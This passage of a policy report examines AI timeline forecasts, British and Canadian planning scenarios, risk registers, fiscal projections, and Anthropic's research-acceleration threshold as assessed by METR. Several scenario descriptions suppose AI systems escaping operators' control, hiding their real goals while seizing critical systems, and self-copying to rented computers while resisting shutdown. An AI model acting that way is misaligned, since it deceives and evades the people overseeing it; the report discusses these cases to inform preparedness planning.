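Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but within weeks he changed his mind about what they implied. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people were updating their views too quickly. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI will automate AI research, but they think it will then lack the data to master other fields, and METR's findings don't address that.

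He also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. Companies use some of their computing power to test ideas, and they have good reason to give their researchers more of it when those researchers become more productive. One published model implies that if this experimental computing had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

Tadepalli's strongest argument concerns self-reported speedups. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and he doubts it would accept that trade. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the best models, and the median answer was 40%. By his calculation, that implies a gain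 of only about 1.3 times. However, OpenAI's question compared the best models with GPT-5.2, an earlier model, rather than with no AI, so the figure probably excludes what GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli expects the true gain to be somewhat higher.

These objections are fairly damaging to the 35–65% estimate for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which needs both steps to go quickly. They are less damaging to the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher, because some of the simpler extrapolations behind it don't depend on how much of the speed-up AI caused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, but that many of the November revisions were overdue.

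Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider advanced AI transformative, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. The executives' answers fit this view so far. If they are right, a very capable AI researcher could arrive years before effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They still want serious reform of institutions and much more work on society's resilience. These projects are slow, and the same organisational inertia that delays AI's effects would delay them too, so a later transformation is a poor reason to postpone preparation.

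### Ten-, five- and two-year assumptions

Assuming in December 2026 that transformative AI is more than ten years away means assuming that it won't arrive before the end of 2036. Even fairly cautious forecasters see a substantial chance that this will prove wrong. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts gave an average chance of 35% that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture. Some of that chance falls after 2036, but the rest is still far too large to ignore. A government could choose to accept the risk and plan on the assumption anyway, but it could not fairly describe the assumption as what experts expect.

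A five-year assumption runs to the end of 2031. In August, all three AI Futures authors' median forecasts for an Automated Coder fell before then. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, gave an average expert estimate of 23% for a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. A reader replied that the announcement had misreported the answers to that question, so the 23% may be wrong.

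A two-year assumption, to the end of 2028, is the easiest to defend if it concerns effects on the whole economy. For capabilities it is contested, because AI Futures now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher well before then. With yearly reviews and a two-year response delay, as in the earlier example, a two-year assumption also doesn't justify putting off any preparations. A five-year assumption justifies putting off those that take up to two years, and a ten-year assumption those that take up to seven.

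These forecasts swing too much to be used to cancel a planning assumption automatically. If a ministry had assumed no full automation of coding within five years as long as the AI Futures Project's main published dates were more than five years away, it would have had to drop the assumption in April 2025, restore it in December when the new model gave 2032, and drop it again in April 2026. The December reversal would have come mostly from a change in method. Older forecasts have swung further. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

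A large revision is still a good reason for a review, and the first step should be to find out whether the revision came from new evidence, a new method or a differently worded question. Yearly reviews may also be too infrequent, since the AI Futures forecast dates moved by a year or more between August and November.

Medians may be the wrong figures to watch. When the AI Impacts median moved by 13 years, the date for a 10% chance moved by only two, from 2029 to 2027. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance of full coding automation by mid-2027 and had a median of mid-2032. By August his median was two and a half years earlier, but his 10% date had not changed. Near dates have less room to move, which explains part of this. But a cheap preparation that is worth starting at a 10% chance would have been worth starting on both occasions. The swings matter most for expensive preparations that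 are worth starting only at a 30% or 50% chance. For those, a ministry can take a small first step, such as securing a site, while it waits to see whether the latest revision lasts.

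## What governments now assume about AI

Governments rarely state assumptions such as "no transformative AI within ten years" explicitly. Readers usually have to infer them from the scenarios officials describe, the risks they leave out, or the growth rate in a budget projection. Britain publishes a lot of this material, so its assumptions are easier to find than most.

### Five scenarios for 2030

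The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios for how AI might develop by the end of the decade. The office supports the government's chief scientific adviser, and it wrote the scenarios with the technology department and the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The adviser wants departments to use the scenarios as a "shared baseline" for long-term planning, though they are not a statement of policy.

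The stories combine six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, how widely available the best systems are, how secure and controllable AI is, how much people use it, how many workers it displaces, and how well countries cooperate. The office scored each from 1 to 5, where 1 and 5 are the most extreme outcomes it considers plausible for 2030. A high score means good security or cooperation, but for displacement it means heavy job losses.

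| Scenario | AI progress | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

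AI capability could follow three trajectories. If progress slows, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. If progress continues, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. If progress accelerates, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The two slow scenarios differ mainly in who can use AI. In Slow Burn, defences mostly hold and few people lose their jobs. In Open Frontier, anyone can download systems nearly as good as the best, which helps both small businesses and criminals, and some AI systems escape their operators' control. AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, people still review most of its work and unemployment stays stable, while in Transformation Economy, firms automate whole roles and unemployment reaches recession levels. In Take-Off, AI automates AI research, and the leading system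 hides its real goals while gaining control of critical systems during an arms race between the United States and China.

### The dates inside the scenarios

The office declined to estimate how likely each of its five scenarios is, but the scenarios still contain assumptions about timing. Even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than in 2026, so all five assume continued progress. At the high end, Transformation Economy and Take-Off both date the arrival of human-level or better AI to 2029. A department that tests its plans only against these scenarios would be relying on something close to "no human-level AI before 2029", though the office never states that assumption. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher is more likely than not to arrive during 2027. They may be wrong, but the five scenarios do not help a department plan for that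 possibility.

The middle trajectory also looks slow for a continuation of current trends. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI could complete about half the time grew from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a doubling about every three months, but an annex to the same document gives a doubling time of about seven months. In the middle trajectory, AI reaches tasks that take a person a month (about 170 working hours) by 2030. Starting from 12 hours, it would reach them in early 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one.

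The later date may still be reasonable. The middle trajectory covers most of the work a person could do remotely and requires errors to be rare, while METR's figure is for software and allows failure half the time. The office also warns against extrapolating from a single benchmark. But readers can't tell how much of the gap is a deliberate allowance for messier work and how much comes from an old growth rate.

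### How the 2023 set changed

Officials developed an earlier set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They started with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones and asked the experts to choose five of the remaining 13. The scenarios were more than a year old when officials published them in April 2025.

One of the original scenarios the office asked departments to consider was "AI Disappoints". The office replaced it with "Slow Burn" because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer. The change came from a decision to rewrite the scenarios, not from a trigger agreed in advance.

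Other changes came more from editorial choices than from evidence. The office lowered the capability score from 3 to 1 in the scenario that became Open Frontier so that it would represent a slowdown. It also added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. A department comparing the two sets therefore can't assume that every difference reflects new evidence about AI.

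At least two and a half years passed between developing the first set and publishing the second. If the third takes as long, it will appear around the start of 2029, the year Take-Off begins.

### Whether scenarios can end an assumption

The health department's use of the scenarios suggests that a department can stop assuming slow AI progress without anyone assigning that outcome a probability. Its officials treated high AI capability as given and tested their strategies against only the three scenarios that include it. They reasoned that the question for health and social care was how Britain would deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether it would exist. The department may have gone too far, because its exercise did not test what would happen to a health strategy that relied on advanced AI if the technology arrived late.

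However, other departments don't have to do the same. The office suggests that policymakers ask how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would need to measure, but it leaves the answers to them. Scenarios can expose assumptions that nobody had noticed, but they are much less effective at changing assumptions that people want to keep. An official who wants to keep planning for slow progress can point out that Slow Burn is one of the five futures in the shared baseline, and that nobody has agreed on an observation that would rule it out.

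The argument for leaving out probabilities is that experts disagree widely, and readers might trust a published figure more than they should. The office also argues that calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Leaving probabilities out does no harm to some decisions. Assumption-based planning, for example, needs only a plausible event that could break an assumption, and Take-Off is an official description of one. But for an expensive preparation, a department needs at least a rough range of probabilities to compare with its threshold for starting.

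Canada's exercise shows how much the choice of scenarios matters when they have no probabilities. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a workshop held in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, the government department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

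The organisers drew up five possible paths for AI capability to 2030:

- a stall, with AI barely better than today
- a plateau after significant progress
- continued fast progress
- acceleration to human-level AI
- exponential growth to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at most or all mental work

They then combined capability with two other uncertainties: whether people can control AI, and how many developers are at the frontier. Three of the resulting five scenarios involve superintelligence. In one, rival powers each control such a system, in another a single power does, and in the third nobody does. Only one of Britain's five scenarios involves superintelligence. The Canadian organisers chose scenarios that would bring out neglected security risks, so the difference does not mean that Canadians think superintelligence is more likely.

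Unlike the British office, Cass-Beggs and da Mota draw a conclusion about timing. They say governments must prepare for the possibility of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years and call it imprudent not to, though they accept that such dates are open to question. This is a think tank's recommendation, not a commitment by the Canadian government. Its end date is also slightly ambiguous, a common flaw of rolling horizons. The workshop took place in 2025 and the report came out in 2026, so "the coming five years" could end in 2030 or 2031.

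### What the national risk assessment leaves out

Britain also ranks the most serious dangers to the country in its classified National Security Risk Assessment, which has a public version, the National Risk Register. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, write that the assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. If so, it would exclude many of the novel risks that advanced AI might bring.

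The government's documents support this only in part. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released an older guide to the method that contains both limits. A risk had to be a credible possibility within two years, which generally meant at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the next year. But an attack could qualify without that estimate if credible evidence showed that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable. Risks that fell short went on a list for future review. The guide also wrongly converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million, so officials who relied on the percentage would have used a limit 100 times lower than intended.

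The UK's 2023 National Risk Register extended its horizon for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five, a change welcomed by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) confirms five years for non-malicious risks and keeps two years for malicious ones, because threats from people can change faster. It mentions no minimum likelihood, and its lowest likelihood band is "less than 0.2%". According to the government's *Fact Sheet 2*, officials designed the original assessment to look 20 years ahead.

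Neither limit would exclude AI today. A five-year window starting in 2026 runs to 2031, which covers everything in Take-Off. To put the yearly chance of a serious loss of control below 1 in 100,000, an official would have to be about 99.995% sure that none would happen in five years, and few forecasters are close to that confident.

The government's risk register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. AI is missing from it mainly because the government classes AI as a chronic risk, a continuous problem that does its damage over many years, and assesses it separately along with climate change and antibiotic resistance. In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Answering for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) said that AI was already covered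 as a chronic risk. Eight days later, also in *Artificial Intelligence*, the technology minister Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was preparing for AI risks that included "very rapid progress with transformative impacts". Both statements can be true, but they suggest very different timetables for preparation.

The chronic label fits some of AI's effects, such as a gradual loss of jobs or trust. AI also remains partly covered by the acute assessment, because departments have to show how chronic risks make sudden ones worse. An official assessing cyberattacks, for example, should allow for AI making them faster. But an AI system that copies itself to outside computers and resists shutdown would be a sudden event with no human attacker, which fits poorly under an entry for cyberattacks.

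Uncertainty alone is not a good reason to omit such an event. The 2026 register gives a 5–25% likelihood to a pandemic from an unidentified pathogen. Past pandemics may give officials some basis for that figure. The lack of any record of AI catastrophes is a reason to use a wide range or a provisional entry. In the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the government says it is reviewing the method, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and will make changes from 2027.

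### The growth rate in the fiscal projections

Budget projections also contain assumptions about AI, usually in the figure for productivity growth. The US Congressional Budget Office includes a small boost from AI over ten years. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, projects the public finances for 50 years in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026). In its baseline, productivity grows by an average of 1.4% a year. Together with changes in the workforce, this produces economic growth of about 1.5% a year, or 16% in a decade.

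The British government's scientists describe very different scenarios for the 2030s. In Augmented Growth, the economy could expand by as much as a third over the decade, or about 2.9% a year, and in Take-Off, growth reaches the levels of the post-war boom. In Transformation Economy, AI is highly capable, but most of the expected growth disappears because unemployed people spend less and much of the profit from AI goes to foreign companies. A forecaster who predicts 1.5% growth may therefore still expect highly capable AI.

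The baseline also assumes that income tax and National Insurance, the payroll tax, will stay at about 18.5% of GDP until the 2070s. The Office for Budget Responsibility explains this by the changing ages of workers and pensioners. Part of its report discusses how AI might affect labour's share of income and tax receipts, but the baseline implies that people will keep earning roughly the same share of national income from work.

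If AI reduced that share by a tenth and these taxes fell in proportion, the government would lose revenue worth nearly 2% of GDP a year, although higher taxes on company profits might make up some of it. By comparison, the largest long-term pressure on revenue in the office's scenarios is the loss of fuel duty and other emissions-related taxes, at about 1.1% of GDP.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score but opposite effects on the public finances. A Treasury that tracked only AI capabilities would not know whether to expect a windfall or a shortfall. It would also have to track wages, hiring and where the profits went.

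The office has good reasons for a plain baseline. It has to show where current policy leads, it describes its projections as illustrations rather than forecasts, and it finds that early action on the public finances costs much less than late action. Assuming an AI boom would give ministers an excuse to postpone that action. But nobody is clearly responsible for the assumption, because the forecasters choose the number and ministers decide how much to rely on it. When a parliamentarian asked in July 2025 whether the Treasury's long-term modelling allowed for AI's effect on productivity, Reynolds (2025), in *Fiscal Policy*, replied for the Treasury that forecasting was the Office for Budget Responsibility's job and pointed to its long-run productivity assumption.

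### Planning by capability instead of by date

Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments stop trying to rank AI risks by likelihood and ask which capabilities they would need in many different crises. They give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself to rented computers. Officials can work out now who would detect this, which agency would take charge and what legal powers they would need to shut the model down, even if they don't know whether or when it will happen. Defence planners have used this approach, called capability-based planning, for decades.

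The method begins with a library of scenarios. The researchers chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each, they picked three yes-or-no features, which give eight combinations, and looked for scenarios that fit them. For loss of control, the features are whether access to the AI is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already been improving itself. Working through the combinations is meant to stop planners from collecting variations on whatever worries them most. In an older set of 15 American national planning scenarios, 12 involved terrorism.

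Next comes a list of capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployed AI systems". Raters assess each capability in each scenario with three yes-or-no gates:

- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for it?
- *Deployable*: could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it because there is no realistic substitute?

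A capability's effectiveness and side effects are each rated from 1 to 3. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, depending on its priorities. Under each rule, a capability's result is the share of scenarios in which it qualifies.

| Decision rule | A capability qualifies in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It applies, its effectiveness is at least 2 and its side effects are at most 2 |
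| Decisive only | Its effectiveness is 3 and its side effects are at most 2 |
| Do no harm | Its effectiveness is at least 2 and its side effects are 1 |
| Load-bearing | It is necessary and its effectiveness is at least 2 |
| Worst case | It is load-bearing and the scenario threatens human existence |

In a pilot, the team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities. Most ranking rules produced nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If a larger study confirmed this, ministers could start on those without first agreeing about the odds or how much risk to accept. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures. Mobilising institutions helps in most crises but was decisive in just 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems was decisive in 32%, the highest share.

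The raters also judged that governments usually could not improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities in time. Existing institutions could handle more of a biological or cyber crisis than of a loss of control, where some scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once. If governments do need that many at once, having half of them might be little better than having none, which would weaken the case for building them up gradually. But a loose definition of "necessary" would produce the same result, and the researchers did the ratings themselves, rating each capability at most twice. They describe the rankings as tentative.

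Some of the method's limits would remain even with more raters. Giving every scenario equal weight still involves judgements about likelihood, because including more cyberattacks in the library makes cyber defences look more valuable. The ratings cover what a government would need, but not what it already has or what each capability would cost to build. The method also deliberately sets no triggers, so a government can't use it to decide when to invest.

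That last limit matters most for capabilities that fail the *Deployable* gate. Someone has to build them before the crisis, so the decision again depends on how long they take to build and when they are likely to be needed. A government can ignore timing for cheap preparations. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which companies and allied regulators would take part in a response, and both could start at once. A secure way to cut off computing power across several countries would take money, law and years of negotiation, so ministers would still need some view of how soon they might use it.

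Britain could add this work to the Cabinet Office's existing National Capabilities Assessment, which covers 23 kinds of emergency response. In 2026, the Cabinet Office had a team challenge the assessment's results for the first time. The UK government (2025) has also begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot that starts from the country's ability to respond to a wider range of scenarios. However, the existing assessment measures preparedness against official planning assumptions about reasonable worst cases. If those assumptions don't include a sudden AI crisis, the assessment can show that Britain is ready for a power cut caused by AI without testing whether anyone could stop the AI.

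## Assumptions and thresholds at AI companies

AI companies can notice that an assumption about AI is failing sooner than governments can, because their staff use new models first. Some have published the assumptions behind their safety plans, or the observations that would make them act.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published its assumptions in 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how the company means to deal with the risks of AGI. The notes to an interview with a co-author, on the podcast AXRP (2025), list these assumptions:

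- Developers will keep using the current approach to building AI.
- Nothing stops AI at the human level.
- Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive.
- Capability will rise roughly continuously, though the rise may accelerate.

Unlike a planner with a rolling horizon, DeepMind does not assume that AGI is more than some number of years away, so its plan has to work whether AGI comes early or late. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has estimated that early AGI systems could emerge within five to ten years, according to The Decoder. Leaving the date open is unlikely to prove wrong, but it also sets no deadline for any preparation.

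The other assumptions could fail. Stated this briefly, none includes an observation that would be grounds for dropping it, though some are easy to suggest. A new kind of AI that overtook today's systems would count against the first. The researchers see no "fundamental blockers" at the human level, so finding one would count against the second. Being wrong about the second would do fairly little harm, since DeepMind would only have prepared for systems that never came.

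A mistake about continuity would be more dangerous. A company that tests each model before building the next assumes that the next won't be drastically more capable. But continuity here means only that capability doesn't jump sharply when inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. If AI does the research, those inputs can grow quickly, and capability could then climb smoothly and still pass several stages in a year. To notice this in time, a company has to measure how fast its own progress is accelerating.

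### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version in force since 8 July 2026 has a threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. It will also treat it as met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

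- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The new rate has to be double both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to research.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, so that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

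Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year a company triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so at the doubled rate the company makes an 81-fold gain in one year.

The words "expects" and "plausible" should make the threshold easier to cross early, because Anthropic can act on a forecast of doubling and doesn't have to prove that AI caused it. But the policy does not specify how confident the company must be that progress has doubled, which matters a good deal when the measurements are rough.

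In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold (quoted in Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Companies must warn investors about risks in such filings, so Anthropic's lawyers had reason to mention even a fairly unlikely one. Some investors may also have taken the statement as good news, because faster research is a commercial advantage. The statement is therefore weak evidence about when Anthropic would meet the threshold, but it shows that the company no longer treated the threshold as remote.

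### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

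METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can still measure progress after models have mastered any single test.

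| Analysis | Progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The analysts also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed, and changing that assumption moves the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the wider range is a better measure of the uncertainty. If the estimate were 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain.

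METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make them a poor comparison. Progress at Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025. However, the benchmarks could understate the later rise, because models increasingly score too close to the maximum for the tests to register further gains.

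Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at the old rate. Including the internal models makes a lasting change look more likely. A government that relied on product launches would therefore have received a weaker signal, and received it later.

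#### How much of it was due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). The team is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the company's staff had no consensus.

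For now, AI mostly helps people do research. It does not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This finding is relevant to the last part of Anthropic's second condition, that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

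Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half by counting the extra computing power that he expects Anthropic gave its researchers for experiments. METR's finding about training compute does not cover this. He uses a model in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{experimental compute})^{0.45}.$$

Suppose AI makes research labour four times as productive and the company also quadruples its experimental compute. Software progress becomes four times as fast, but the gain in labour productivity alone would have made it only about 2.1 times as fast. The objection is good, but it may not change whether the second condition is met. AI's share could be somewhat below half and still be "substantial", and the company might not have added the compute without AI. But the policy lists compute among the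 other factors, which suggests leaving it out of AI's share.

#### Who controlled the evidence

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind the published conclusions.

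Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR never asked for or received access to the unreleased models. It disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

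These limits are a reason for caution, but they do not suggest that METR overstated the acceleration to please its host. The company had said in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, so a lower finding would have suited it better. An evaluation by an outsider with this much access is clearly better than a company's word alone. For a government deciding whether to drop an assumption, the next improvement would be to let its own experts see the redacted parts. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

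### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. The day after METR published the assessment, she argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already. Her reasons were that progress was about twice as fast and that AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast. The policy requires only that this explanation be plausible.

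Cotra also explains that doubling overall progress would require efficiency to improve three times as fast as usual if computing power kept growing at its ordinary rate. In the ordinary year described above, computing power and efficiency each triple. Doubling the pace means an 81-fold total gain in one year, so if computing power only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which would ordinarily take three years. With more cautious assumptions, she estimates that efficiency would improve two to three times as fast as usual.

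If labour and experimental compute matter equally to this work, making it go two to three times faster requires speeding up labour by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she suggests AI may now be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. She calls the figure very uncertain, and Tadepalli's doubts about staff reports of such large gains also apply here. Still, if the reasoning behind it is even roughly right, a threshold for overall progress is a late signal, because researchers would have sped up a great deal before the company crossed it.

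Researchers' productivity would give an earlier signal, but it is hard to measure. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

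There are two reasonable objections to Cotra's reading. First, METR's main estimate is 1.9, not 2, and plausible values go well below that. Second, METR compared recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires double the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that fastest rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, 1.9 becomes about 1.6. However, Anthropic only has to *expect* a doubling, and a company that sees progress at 1.9 times the old rate and no bottleneck ahead would find it hard to deny that it expects one.

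The company was less certain in private. Its public risk report of August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

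METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

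METR published its review nearly four months after 15 July. If the rate of progress had really doubled, Anthropic made more than seven months' worth of progress at the old rate before the public learned that it might have crossed the threshold. This is a serious weakness in any threshold for acceleration, because the same delay uses up more warning time when progress is faster, which is when the threshold matters.

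### What crossing it would require

Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop Anthropic from training or releasing models. The company plans to complete ambitious security projects, keep detailed logs of its AI development, test its models for dangerous tendencies and publish the results. It also says what every leading developer should be able to show at this stage, such as a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It does not promise to meet that standard if its competitors don't.

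Anthropic must have at least one outside organisation review a full risk report if the report covers a model above the threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers must have no financial ties to Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's board, must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days.

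Anthropic must delay its work only in certain situations. In one, it has or will soon have a model above the threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It must then hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. In another, every competitor at this level can already make such an argument, and Anthropic must match their overall standard. Either kind of evidence would be hard to get with several companies close together and hiding their best models. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but its leaders would decide at the time.

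In practice, this threshold triggers a review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, McCandlish, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to continue. If they justify continuing largely by pointing to the risks from other companies, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Their approval is a real check, but it comes after the company has determined that it crossed the threshold, and a company that benefits from faster research has an obvious reason to wait for better data before deciding that it has.

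Anthropic defends the design by arguing that if one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related argument in September. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that he urged the whole industry to slow down while METR was still examining his company. Anthropic's argument may be sound, but it applies to every leading company. If each makes its pause depend on the others, all of them can cross the threshold and continue.

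Regular reporting also adds a delay. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and each can describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier. A model that staff began using just after the date one report describes might not appear in a regular report for seven months. If the pace of progress has doubled, that is equivalent to 14 months of progress at the old rate. The policy partly addresses this by requiring a separate analysis within 30 days once the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

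### Rewriting the threshold

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a binary trigger in Anthropic's earlier, stricter policy, under which the company would stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it was certain the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped the trigger in February 2026. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to take on such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

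*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The company had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. These points fairly answer people who thought the company had broken an unconditional promise. They also mean the old trigger was weaker than it looked, because the company could remove it before it took effect.

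Anthropic added the research threshold in October 2024, divided it into two in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised the threshold's definition again in April and July of that year. Anthropic wrote that neither of the April changes significantly altered the policy's substance, though the policy's change log records "some substantive changes" to the definition.

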